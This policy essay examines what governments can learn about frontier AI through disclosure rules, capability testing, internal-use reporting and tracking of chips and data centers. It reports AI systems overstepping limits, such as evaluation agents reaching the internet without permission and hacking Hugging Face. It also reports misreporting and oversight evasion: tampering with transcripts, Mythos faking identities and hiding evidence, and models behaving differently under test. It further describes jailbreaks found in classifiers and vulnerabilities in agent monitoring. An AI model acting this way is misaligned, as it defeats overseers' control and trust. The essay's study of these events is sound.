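- **Safety cases.** Developers should publish their reasons for thinking that their models won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed. No regulator would have to approve these documents.
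- **Whistleblower protections.** The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

The first measure goes well beyond what a customer could learn, because it covers models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) was more cautious about unreleased models. Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a framework for managing severe risks, certify that they follow it, and, when they deploy a model, release a "system card" summarizing their tests. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic had discussed cutoffs to spare small companies, such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It opposed rigid government standards, arguing that evaluation methods become outdated "within months", and it expected disclosure to help lawmakers judge whether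 they needed further rules.

Anthropic and its main rivals already did much of this voluntarily, so the law would have required little more of them. It would mainly have stopped them from withdrawing the disclosures later. By 2026 Amodei was writing that policies of this kind "are not enough".

Winter and Bullock propose collecting the most information. They want developers to publish whatever isn't sensitive and to send the rest, such as the results of internal safety tests, to a federal agency in confidence. Auditors would then check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Winter and Bullock also want federal protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers that break no law. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A company that released a similar model without warning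 would probably have done nothing illegal.

| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | Who would learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | How products on the market perform; trends in published research and computing power | Mainly governments |
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | New capabilities before release; training goals; safety cases | The public |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Safety frameworks; a summary of tests at release | The public |
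| Winter and Bullock, 2026 | Safety frameworks, internal test results, security measures and audit findings | The public for some of it, a government agency for the rest |

### Three predictions from 2021

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not build monitoring capacity. Governments have since built some, including a well-funded institute in the UK, so events are only a partial test of those predictions.

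They predicted that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release harmful technology, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. The "nudification" apps that the EU explicitly banned only in December 2026 partly fit this prediction. But people could find out about those apps without a monitoring program, and better measurement wouldn't have given the EU the clear prohibition it lacked.

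Their second prediction has held up best. They expected the gap in knowledge between companies and governments to widen, new products to surprise policymakers, and hurried, imprecise laws to follow. ChatGPT's arrival midway through work on the EU's AI Act fits this pattern. So do the hurried export controls that the Trump administration placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, although those were an executive action rather than a law.

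Governments can also be slow to learn about incidents after a model is in use. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses the break-in at Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI models, and warns that even the EU's reporting requirement for such events has important limits. It also cites a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light only later.

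The monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed would have helped with some of these surprises. A government that followed published research on scaling laws had a reasonable chance of anticipating something like ChatGPT. But a government with only an ordinary customer's access would have learned little about Mythos before Anthropic announced it.

The remaining prediction was that the private sector would fund its own measurement schemes and design them around commercial interests. The record is mixed. The UK's institute is public, and Winter and Bullock count METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, as independent. But under California's and New York's transparency laws, developers write the safety frameworks they must publish, so they decide much of what gets measured.

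### Rules that stick and agencies that take years to build

A government may struggle to get rid of a rule that turns out to be bad. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistake in a federal statute could last for years. They apply the same reasoning to deregulation. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones, and Congress would probably not have returned to the subject soon.

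The premise that rules are hard to reverse is weaker for some kinds of rule than for others. President Trump, for example, revoked Biden's AI executive order in a day. The premise also creates a problem for people who use it to argue for monitoring first. If a legislature can't easily repeal a bad law, it will also struggle to pass a good one, so a year of careful monitoring may produce excellent evidence without the votes to act on it. Winter and Bullock's partial solution is to let an agency set and update details such as the definition of a frontier model, so that each correction doesn't need a new statute.

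The case for building capacity early is stronger. Private companies can pay AI experts many times what a government can, and the American government's hiring procedures are slow. An agency also needs staff who can interpret trade secrets and secure ways to receive them. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They report that the UK's AI Security Institute gets about ten times the government funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also discussed what a better-funded American agency would do, including testing models, setting standards and writing cybersecurity requirements for government suppliers, in an interview summarized in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026).

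Reporting duties would give such an agency practice. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Starting early matters partly because officials would make their first mistakes while handling less important information.

Winter and Bullock call the strategy "radical" because they want governments to spend almost without limit on it. They assume that AI could change society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and conclude that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth paying for. This goes too far, because governments need more than money. An agency that assigns its few experts to measures that will probably fail has fewer of them for its other work.

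### Agreement among people who expect different futures

Support for monitoring doesn't depend on expecting AI to transform the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they oppose licensing powerful models and other policies meant to keep them in a few hands. But they call improving transparency "unconditionally helpful" and want policymakers to treat evidence gathering as a goal in its own right. They complain, for instance, that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports and so contains the incidents journalists chose to cover. They also complain that there is very little research on how attackers actually use AI.

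Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency requirements, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government among their "no regret" policies, meaning policies that would help even if their view of AI were wrong.

Kokotajlo holds nearly the opposite view. *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with several others, describes a rapid path to superintelligence. In November 2025, he and two of his co-authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. The *AI 2027* team's median estimates of when AI could do virtually everything as well as top humans ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet all five agreed that independent auditors should evaluate frontier systems during and after training, that governments should build the expertise to track the industry,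 and that officials should watch for AI systems rapidly improving themselves in secret.

A failed prediction in the same essay shows how hard forecasting is. Both sides thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast proved wrong in 2026, when AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. A detailed plan built on anyone's forecast looks risky when people with such different views can share a prediction that fails within about a year. The failure also suggests that there may be less time for monitoring than either side assumed.

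More recent proposals have also been chosen to be useful in many futures. In August 2026 the think tank IFP published 23 measures for dealing with AI systems that do AI research. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, each had to be cheap or clearly beneficial even if that kind of automation proved unlikely, and none could create a regulator that others would probably misuse. Measures on transparency and state capacity come first. Clark (2026), who had co-written the case for monitoring five years earlier, said in *Import AI 468* that such policies would give countries more options. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, cites Winter and Bullock in support of policies that increase "option value", the benefit of being able to choose later.

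The agreement covers what to find out but not how to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will fully resolve the dispute over AI risk, because the two camps start from different worldviews. If a developer disclosed that its model had made AI research ten times faster, one camp might call for a halt and the other for better cyberdefenses. Some advocates also think that small, uncontroversial demands are a poor political strategy.

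In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that both camps supported transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that they had yet to see concrete federal action.

### A worked decision

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether a legislature acts on what it learns. Suppose it is considering a detailed AI rule. The rule is worth +10 to society if it fits the way AI develops and −6 if it doesn't, and having no rule counts as zero. These numbers are invented. Today the legislature has a 50% chance of getting the rule right, so acting now is worth

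0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.

Now suppose that a year of monitoring costs 1 and raises the chance of a fitting rule to 80%. If the legislature then acts, the result is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) − 1 = 5.8.

Any harm that an early rule would have prevented during that year must be subtracted from this figure. Monitoring first is still better if that harm is less than 3.8.

But the legislature may never act. Call the probability that it does q. If it doesn't, society has paid for the monitoring and has no rule, so the expected value of monitoring first is

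6.8q − 1.

This is greater than 2 only when q is more than 3/6.8, or about 0.44. If the year's delay also causes harm worth 2, q has to be more than about 0.74.

| Chance that the legislature acts after monitoring | Value if the delay causes no harm | Value if the delay causes harm worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 75% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| *Acting now, for comparison* | *2* | *2* |

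The answer also depends on how much the legislature learns from monitoring. If monitoring raises the chance of a fitting rule only to 60%, q has to be above 0.83, even if the delay does no harm. It also matters how hard bad rules are to undo. If the legislature could repeal a bad rule quickly enough to limit the damage to 2, acting now would be worth 4, and q would have to be above about 0.66.

Congress's recent record suggests that q is low. The calculation so far has assumed that Congress could certainly act now, but a Congress that is unlikely to pass a rule next year is probably unlikely to pass one today. If the chance of passage is q in both cases, acting now is worth only 2q, and monitoring first is better whenever q is above about 0.21. The higher threshold of 0.44 applies to a legislature that has the votes for a detailed rule now and may lose them. California was close to that position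 in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047 but the governor vetoed it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers on any of this. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The calculation can't settle what a real legislature should do, but it shows that someone can accept that AI is very uncertain and that information helps, and still prefer to act now because they expect serious harm in the meantime or doubt that lawmakers will follow through.

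### Objections to building government capacity

One of the four objections Winter and Bullock answer is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They admit that this could happen, and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They add that collecting reports, testing models and hiring experts do not lend themselves to abuse. This is convincing for those measures, but less so for the flexible legal authorities they also recommend, because an agency that can redefine which models a law covers can expand its own reach.

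Bullock (2026) later added that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that can respond in a competent, targeted way. The export controls of June 2026 give this some support, because they used a power that the government already had and would still have had if officials had been kept ignorant. It is harder to know whether better-informed officials would have used that power more narrowly. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the longer run. They expect each powerful new technology to bring demands for similar controls, until an emergency response has become a permanent expansion of government power.

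The objection about democratic legitimacy is that agencies can change rules quickly partly because fewer people have a say. The US Supreme Court has also limited how much rulemaking Congress can hand to them. Winter and Bullock reply that governments must strike a balance, and that an unprepared government could end up with something much less democratic, such as a crash program to build advanced AI under state control. This reply is weak because it compares delegation with a worst case and doesn't say how much an agency should decide without the legislature. It also relies on oversight from Congress, which Winter and Bullock themselves say has failed to pass AI legislation. Congress can still hold hearings and cut budgets, but an agency has less to fear from a legislature that rarely changes the law.

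Winter and Bullock take the danger of concentrated power more seriously. They left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use its control over AI to entrench itself or punish opponents. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also note that in a real emergency, people might want the government to have those powers.

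They admit that this problem has no full solution, but suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* goes further and proposes that the executive branch get approval from Congress before certain high-risk uses of AI. Both ideas would restrain how a government uses its own AI systems, but would do little about pressure on a private developer, which was the issue in the Anthropic dispute. Leaving out emergency powers is still reasonable, but it removes one of the fastest options from a strategy meant to keep options open.

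The last objection is that private governance is enough. Ball argues that AI governance should depend on private mechanisms at least as much as on government. Winter and Bullock reply that the leading proposals for private regulators, including Ball's, need a competent government office to license or supervise them. Companies that agree on standards also have no legal power to make a reckless competitor follow them. This is their best reply, although Ball already accepts that government has a role. It shows that a country needs at least one capable public office, but not that it should spend almost without limit.

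## What can governments find out about what frontier models can do?

Britain and the United States each have a public office that tests frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent. Even then, officials learn only what their tests can reveal, and a test can go wrong at several points.

### How a capability evaluation works

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into a hospital's computer network. Evaluators can't try this on a real hospital, so they first work out what an attacker would have to do, such as finding a flaw in the software, getting in and copying patient records unnoticed. They then pick tasks to represent those steps. Their choice of tasks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. For example, a quiz about software flaws would overstate the danger from a model that knows the theory but loses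 track of a long attack, and understate the danger from one that does badly on quizzes but is good at trying one approach after another.

Next, the evaluators build the tasks. A typical one gives the model a practice network and asks for a file that it can reach only by breaking in, so a computer can check whether it succeeded. The tasks need a range of difficulty, because a test that every model fails or every model passes can't show which models are stronger or how much they have improved. A test that every model passes is called saturated. Charnock and colleagues note that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering, may be close to saturation for the best models. Tasks can also leak onto the internet, and a later model may score well because it saw the answers in training.

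The evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They give the model tools and time to reason, and they often use a version without the usual refusals to see what a criminal who got around them could do. A careless team can get a low score from a dangerous model, much as early users missed GPT-4's ability to play chess. A reasoning model may also need expensive computation to solve a problem, so an evaluator who stops early to stay within budget may miss something that a rich attacker would find.

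Testing a model's capabilities can itself be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face started as a capability evaluation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cyber tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Evaluators rely on transcripts to learn what happened, so tampering makes test results less reliable as well as being a security problem. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and nobody yet has a dependable way to correct for this.

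Evaluators who score only an agent's final answer can miss a lot. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only that the booking exists won't notice a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

The last step is to judge risk from a score, and two governments could accept the same score and still disagree about the danger. The judgment depends on facts that no test of the model can supply, such as how many people want to attack hospitals and lack only the skill, who will have access to the model, and how quickly hospitals fix known flaws.

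Governments should treat high and low scores differently, because a success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right way to ask.

### One success and repeated success

A single average can hide how unreliable a model is. A model that answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try may still be too unreliable for a long job in which it has to be right every time.

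If the model's errors are independent, the chance of five right answers in a row is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting fifty steps right in a row is about 22%. Real errors are not independent, because a model tends to fail on the same questions again, but a job with many steps still requires far more reliability than a typical test measures.

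The same arithmetic makes a low score on a dangerous capability less reassuring, because an attacker who can retry without getting caught needs only one success. A model that completes an attack in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A government therefore needs to know the best result a model achieves over many attempts at a dangerous task, and how often its safeguards fail. Measuring the failure rate takes a lot of testing. A filter that never fails in 300 independent tests could still have a failure rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a filter handling 100,000 such requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

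### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, AISI researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions of a model, give it difficult tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and pass the results to the developer. The institute works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it can't approve or ban a model.

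Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute had expanded its technical team to more than 30 researchers by May 2024, and it has kept attracting specialists even though it pays less than the companies do.

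Good access can help government testers find weaknesses in a company's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful content. The testers found several ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of harmful request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. An ordinary customer could have found some of these weaknesses, but probably more slowly.

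That access depends on goodwill because AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days.

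British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. But AISI said in a letter that September that no organization outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. In October the AI minister announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would give the government less power over an American company that used a new model only internally.

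AISI's findings do reach people in power. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. In it, the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham then announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. Britain seems to have avoided the outcome Whittlestone and Clark feared, a measurement office with no connection to decision-makers. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham also asked companies to be open about risks and to report incidents quickly, but he did not require them to do either.

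### The American center and the June 2026 order

The American office began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 the office had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The office tests models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks.

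On paper, officials have good access to frontier models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they can test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

The office is weak. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. In April 2026 it lost a new director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and as of November the head of its parent agency was filling in. Associated Press reported that month that the office had stopped publishing its research and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*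 relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Some think this could bring the office more influence and money. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress its findings, which is hard to rule out now that the office doesn't publish its research.

No statute protects the center. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

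President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 added a separate review, run largely by security agencies. The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review works as follows:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, and a model that does becomes a "covered frontier model".
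3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Earlier drafts allowed 90 days of access, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be very good at biology or at automating AI research without qualifying as a covered frontier model.

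The White House declared the framework final on August 3 but didn't release it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose who took part. OpenAI said it had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". If a company stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether its model did well or badly, or never went through the review.

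The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would help officials get the tests right, but the public would still see nothing. There is good reason to keep the cyber tasks secret, since developers could train models on published ones, but that doesn't justify hiding which companies took part.

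### What published government tests have found

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is a good example of monitoring because it tracks the same abilities over time. The institute grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to a summary by DIGIT. In 2025, for the first time, a model completed an expert-level task, which can require ten years of experience. On software tasks that take a person an hour, the success rate rose from below 5% to more than 40% in two years.

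The report also found that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling about every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that rate, the length grows about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) in a year. The trend applies only to some tasks, and one expert-level success doesn't show how often models succeed, but a rule based on the 2025 scores would already be out of date.

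In a later study, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used cyber tasks to compare models that anyone can download with closed models that companies keep on their own servers. Two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Officials can use this result as a rough deadline. If a new closed model turns out to be good at hacking, defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download something similar. The true gap could be longer, because two models with matching scores on a set of tasks may not be equally dangerous in a real attack. The study also shows that a government can learn a lot without a company's consent, since it needs no permission to download an open model.

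The most important finding from a test is sometimes how the model behaved, not its score. During an AISI test in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos created fake identities to get approval for its actions and rewrote files to hide evidence, though nobody had told it to, according to Eastern Eye. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. A pass rate would not have captured this behavior, but one test can't show how often it occurs.

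### Companies use their strongest models first

All of these tests work best for a model that the developer is about to release. By then, employees may have been using it for months, and some of the most important risks come from that use. For example, a model with access to the developer's systems could put weaknesses into software or corrupt the training data for the next model.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are most concerned that AI could speed up AI research. Better models do more of the research, which produces still better models. This might lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress happen in months. That depends partly on the returns to research effort, *r*, which measures whether growth in research labor outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. After AI takes over all the research, progress would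 fade if *r* is below 1, continue at the same rate if it equals 1, and accelerate if it is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates rest on limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. The companies hold most of the data that would settle the question.

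Existing reporting rules don't fill this gap. Chan and colleagues find that they either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what to measure. The definition of an internal model also matters. Kwon and Casper count only systems unavailable outside the company, while Charnock and colleagues also include public models that staff use for sensitive work such as generating training data. The broader definition seems better for this purpose, because giving customers access to a model doesn't make it safer inside the company.

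### Reports at release and at fixed intervals

A rule can require a company to report when it releases a model, or at regular intervals whether or not it releases anything. If a developer starts using a new model internally on January 1 and releases it on June 1, the first kind of rule would not require a report on the model until June, while the second could require one months earlier.

| When the duty or option applies | When officials first hear about the model | Delay after internal use begins |
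|---|---|---|
| At release | June 1 | 151 days |
| Up to 30 days before release, as in the federal review | May 2 at the earliest | At least 121 days |
| Every 90 days | April 1 at the latest | Up to 90 days |
| At each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first | January 1, if the developer counts the model as a major update | None, or up to 90 days |

The federal row is for a developer that waits for the 30-day window. The developer could ask for a determination earlier, while the model is still in development, but is not required to.

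Charnock and colleagues propose the option in the last row for benchmark scores. It combines the two approaches, and its regular deadline limits the damage if a developer decides that an update wasn't "major".

Regular reports also produce comparable figures, so officials can notice a change even when no new product comes out. Reports at release describe the model that people will use, and outsiders can check them, while a quarterly report may describe an unfinished model that the company replaces two weeks later. Frequent testing is also a burden, since long tests of AI agents are expensive and hard to run reliably. Regular reports are still more important for a government that wants to understand how companies use their models internally.

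A fixed reporting interval that works now might not work for long. If progress became ten times faster, a 90-day gap between reports would contain 900 days of progress at today's pace, about two and a half years. Officials would then need either immediate notice of large jumps in capability or people inside the company.

### Indicators of automated AI research

Two of the 2026 proposals list what developers should measure:

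| What officials would learn | Proposed indicators | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI research could start to accelerate itself | How a company divides research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI workers | Chan and colleagues |
| Whether it already has | Share of research contributions made by AI; improvements in algorithmic efficiency | Chan and colleagues |
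| How capable and heavily used the internal models are | Scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro; share of internal inference that goes to internal models | Charnock and colleagues |
| How closely people supervise the work | How long models work without human steering; share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | Charnock and colleagues |
| How the company handles loss-of-control risks | Procedures for expanding internal use; incidents involving internal models | Chan and colleagues |

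Companies already publish some information about how much they use AI in their own work. Anthropic reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, and that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In more general terms, OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google says that AI plays some role in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas.

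These disclosures are informative but hard to compare. "Almost all work" could mean that AI designs experiments or fixes typing errors. Even Anthropic's precise figures measure different things. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as fast. Yet Anthropic also reported that staff using Mythos Preview were on average four times as productive. Both figures can be true, because AI also helps people with the work they still supervise closely. But research may speed up by less than staff productivity if researchers are waiting for experiments to finish.

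An official who saw only the 80% figure might think that automation was nearly complete, while one who saw only the 26% figure might think it had barely begun. A standard set of indicators would prevent some of this confusion and make it harder for companies to publish whichever figure suits them at the time. Even an agreed indicator can mislead once companies know that officials are watching it, so it helps to collect several.

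Some disclosures have drawbacks. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel pressure to move theirs too. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public summaries and sending detailed figures to regulators or to auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. They also argue, too optimistically, that revealing worrying practices is ultimately in a developer's interest because the developer can fix them before they cause an incident. A company that expects bad publicity or a delayed launch has an obvious reason to say less, which is a good argument for making the reports mandatory.

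### What developers could share before and during training

Officials could also learn about a model before it is finished. Developers could usefully disclose how a new model relates to existing ones. If it is a smaller copy of a public model, for example, outsiders can guess what safety training it probably had. Developers worry that disclosing this would alert competitors to a new training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues recommend telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

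Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a model internally. Testing would then happen before a model first gets access to company systems, instead of at the end of the process. This would slow research, especially if a company had to wait for outside testers every time it improved a model. A rule might apply only to large jumps in capability or to new permissions, but someone would have to decide what counts as a large jump.

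Another option is to station outside auditors or supervisors inside AI companies, much as the United States does with nuclear inspectors and bank examiners. A small trial suggests that this can work for AI. A researcher from the testing group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic agreed to that exercise, and AI companies, unlike nuclear plants, can limit or end inspectors' access whenever they like.

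## What can governments find out about computing power and deployment?

Outsiders can measure computing power better than almost anything else about frontier AI. A company can turn a government tester away, but it can't easily hide a building that needs as much electricity as a city. Outsiders know much less about deployment, meaning who uses the models and for what.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments can keep track of computing power because it is detectable, it is quantifiable, and very few companies supply it. None of these is true of a research idea, which an engineer can take to a new job without leaving any record. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

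Belfield wrote that the case for tracking computing power would be far weaker if algorithms improved a lot, as they have. Counting chips can still help a government find the companies building the most advanced models, but it will miss small developers that catch up using few chips.

### Counting chips

Epoch AI estimates chip sales mostly from companies' financial reports. Nvidia, which accounts for most of the world's AI computing power, doesn't consistently publish sales by type of chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore starts with Nvidia's total revenue, divides it among chip types using the company's comments to investors, and uses chip prices to estimate how many of each were sold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2023, with a range of 356,000 to 501,000.

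This method works less well for Huawei, because Epoch AI has no comparable revenue data. Epoch AI warns against taking its error ranges for Huawei's chips too literally. Outside estimates are therefore weakest for China, the country American officials most want to know about.

Chip counts can also be a poor measure of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Epoch AI therefore converts its counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

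Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. The computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 6-fold in 2023.

The world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in simple arithmetic operations rose 2.6-fold. An official who tracked only computing capacity would have underestimated the growth in agent capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

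Sales figures don't show where chips end up. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries can record the same shipment differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it would give customs officers a good place to start looking.

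### Watching data centers from above

To find out where the chips are, Epoch AI looks for the buildings. Large AI data centers have three features that distinguish them from warehouses in satellite images: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers combines the images with building permits and company statements. Almost all of the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of how much computing goes on inside:

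IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

"IT power" is the power available to the computing hardware. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights.

At a Google data center in Omaha, for example, an image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model put their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Few estimates match this closely. Epoch AI once mistook another type of cooler for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

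Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Memphis, shows how closely outsiders can follow construction. Workers were clearing land there in February 2025. By September, images showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page. SpaceX's S-1, a filing required before a company sells shares to the public, later described a first cluster of about 210 megawatts. When claims circulated that the site had reached a gigawatt, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported satellite images suggesting that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling. By June 2026, Epoch AI's estimate had reached 946 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 used by the city of San Diego.

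In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 second, behind a site of about 1,037 megawatts in New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic use. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, the range is about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

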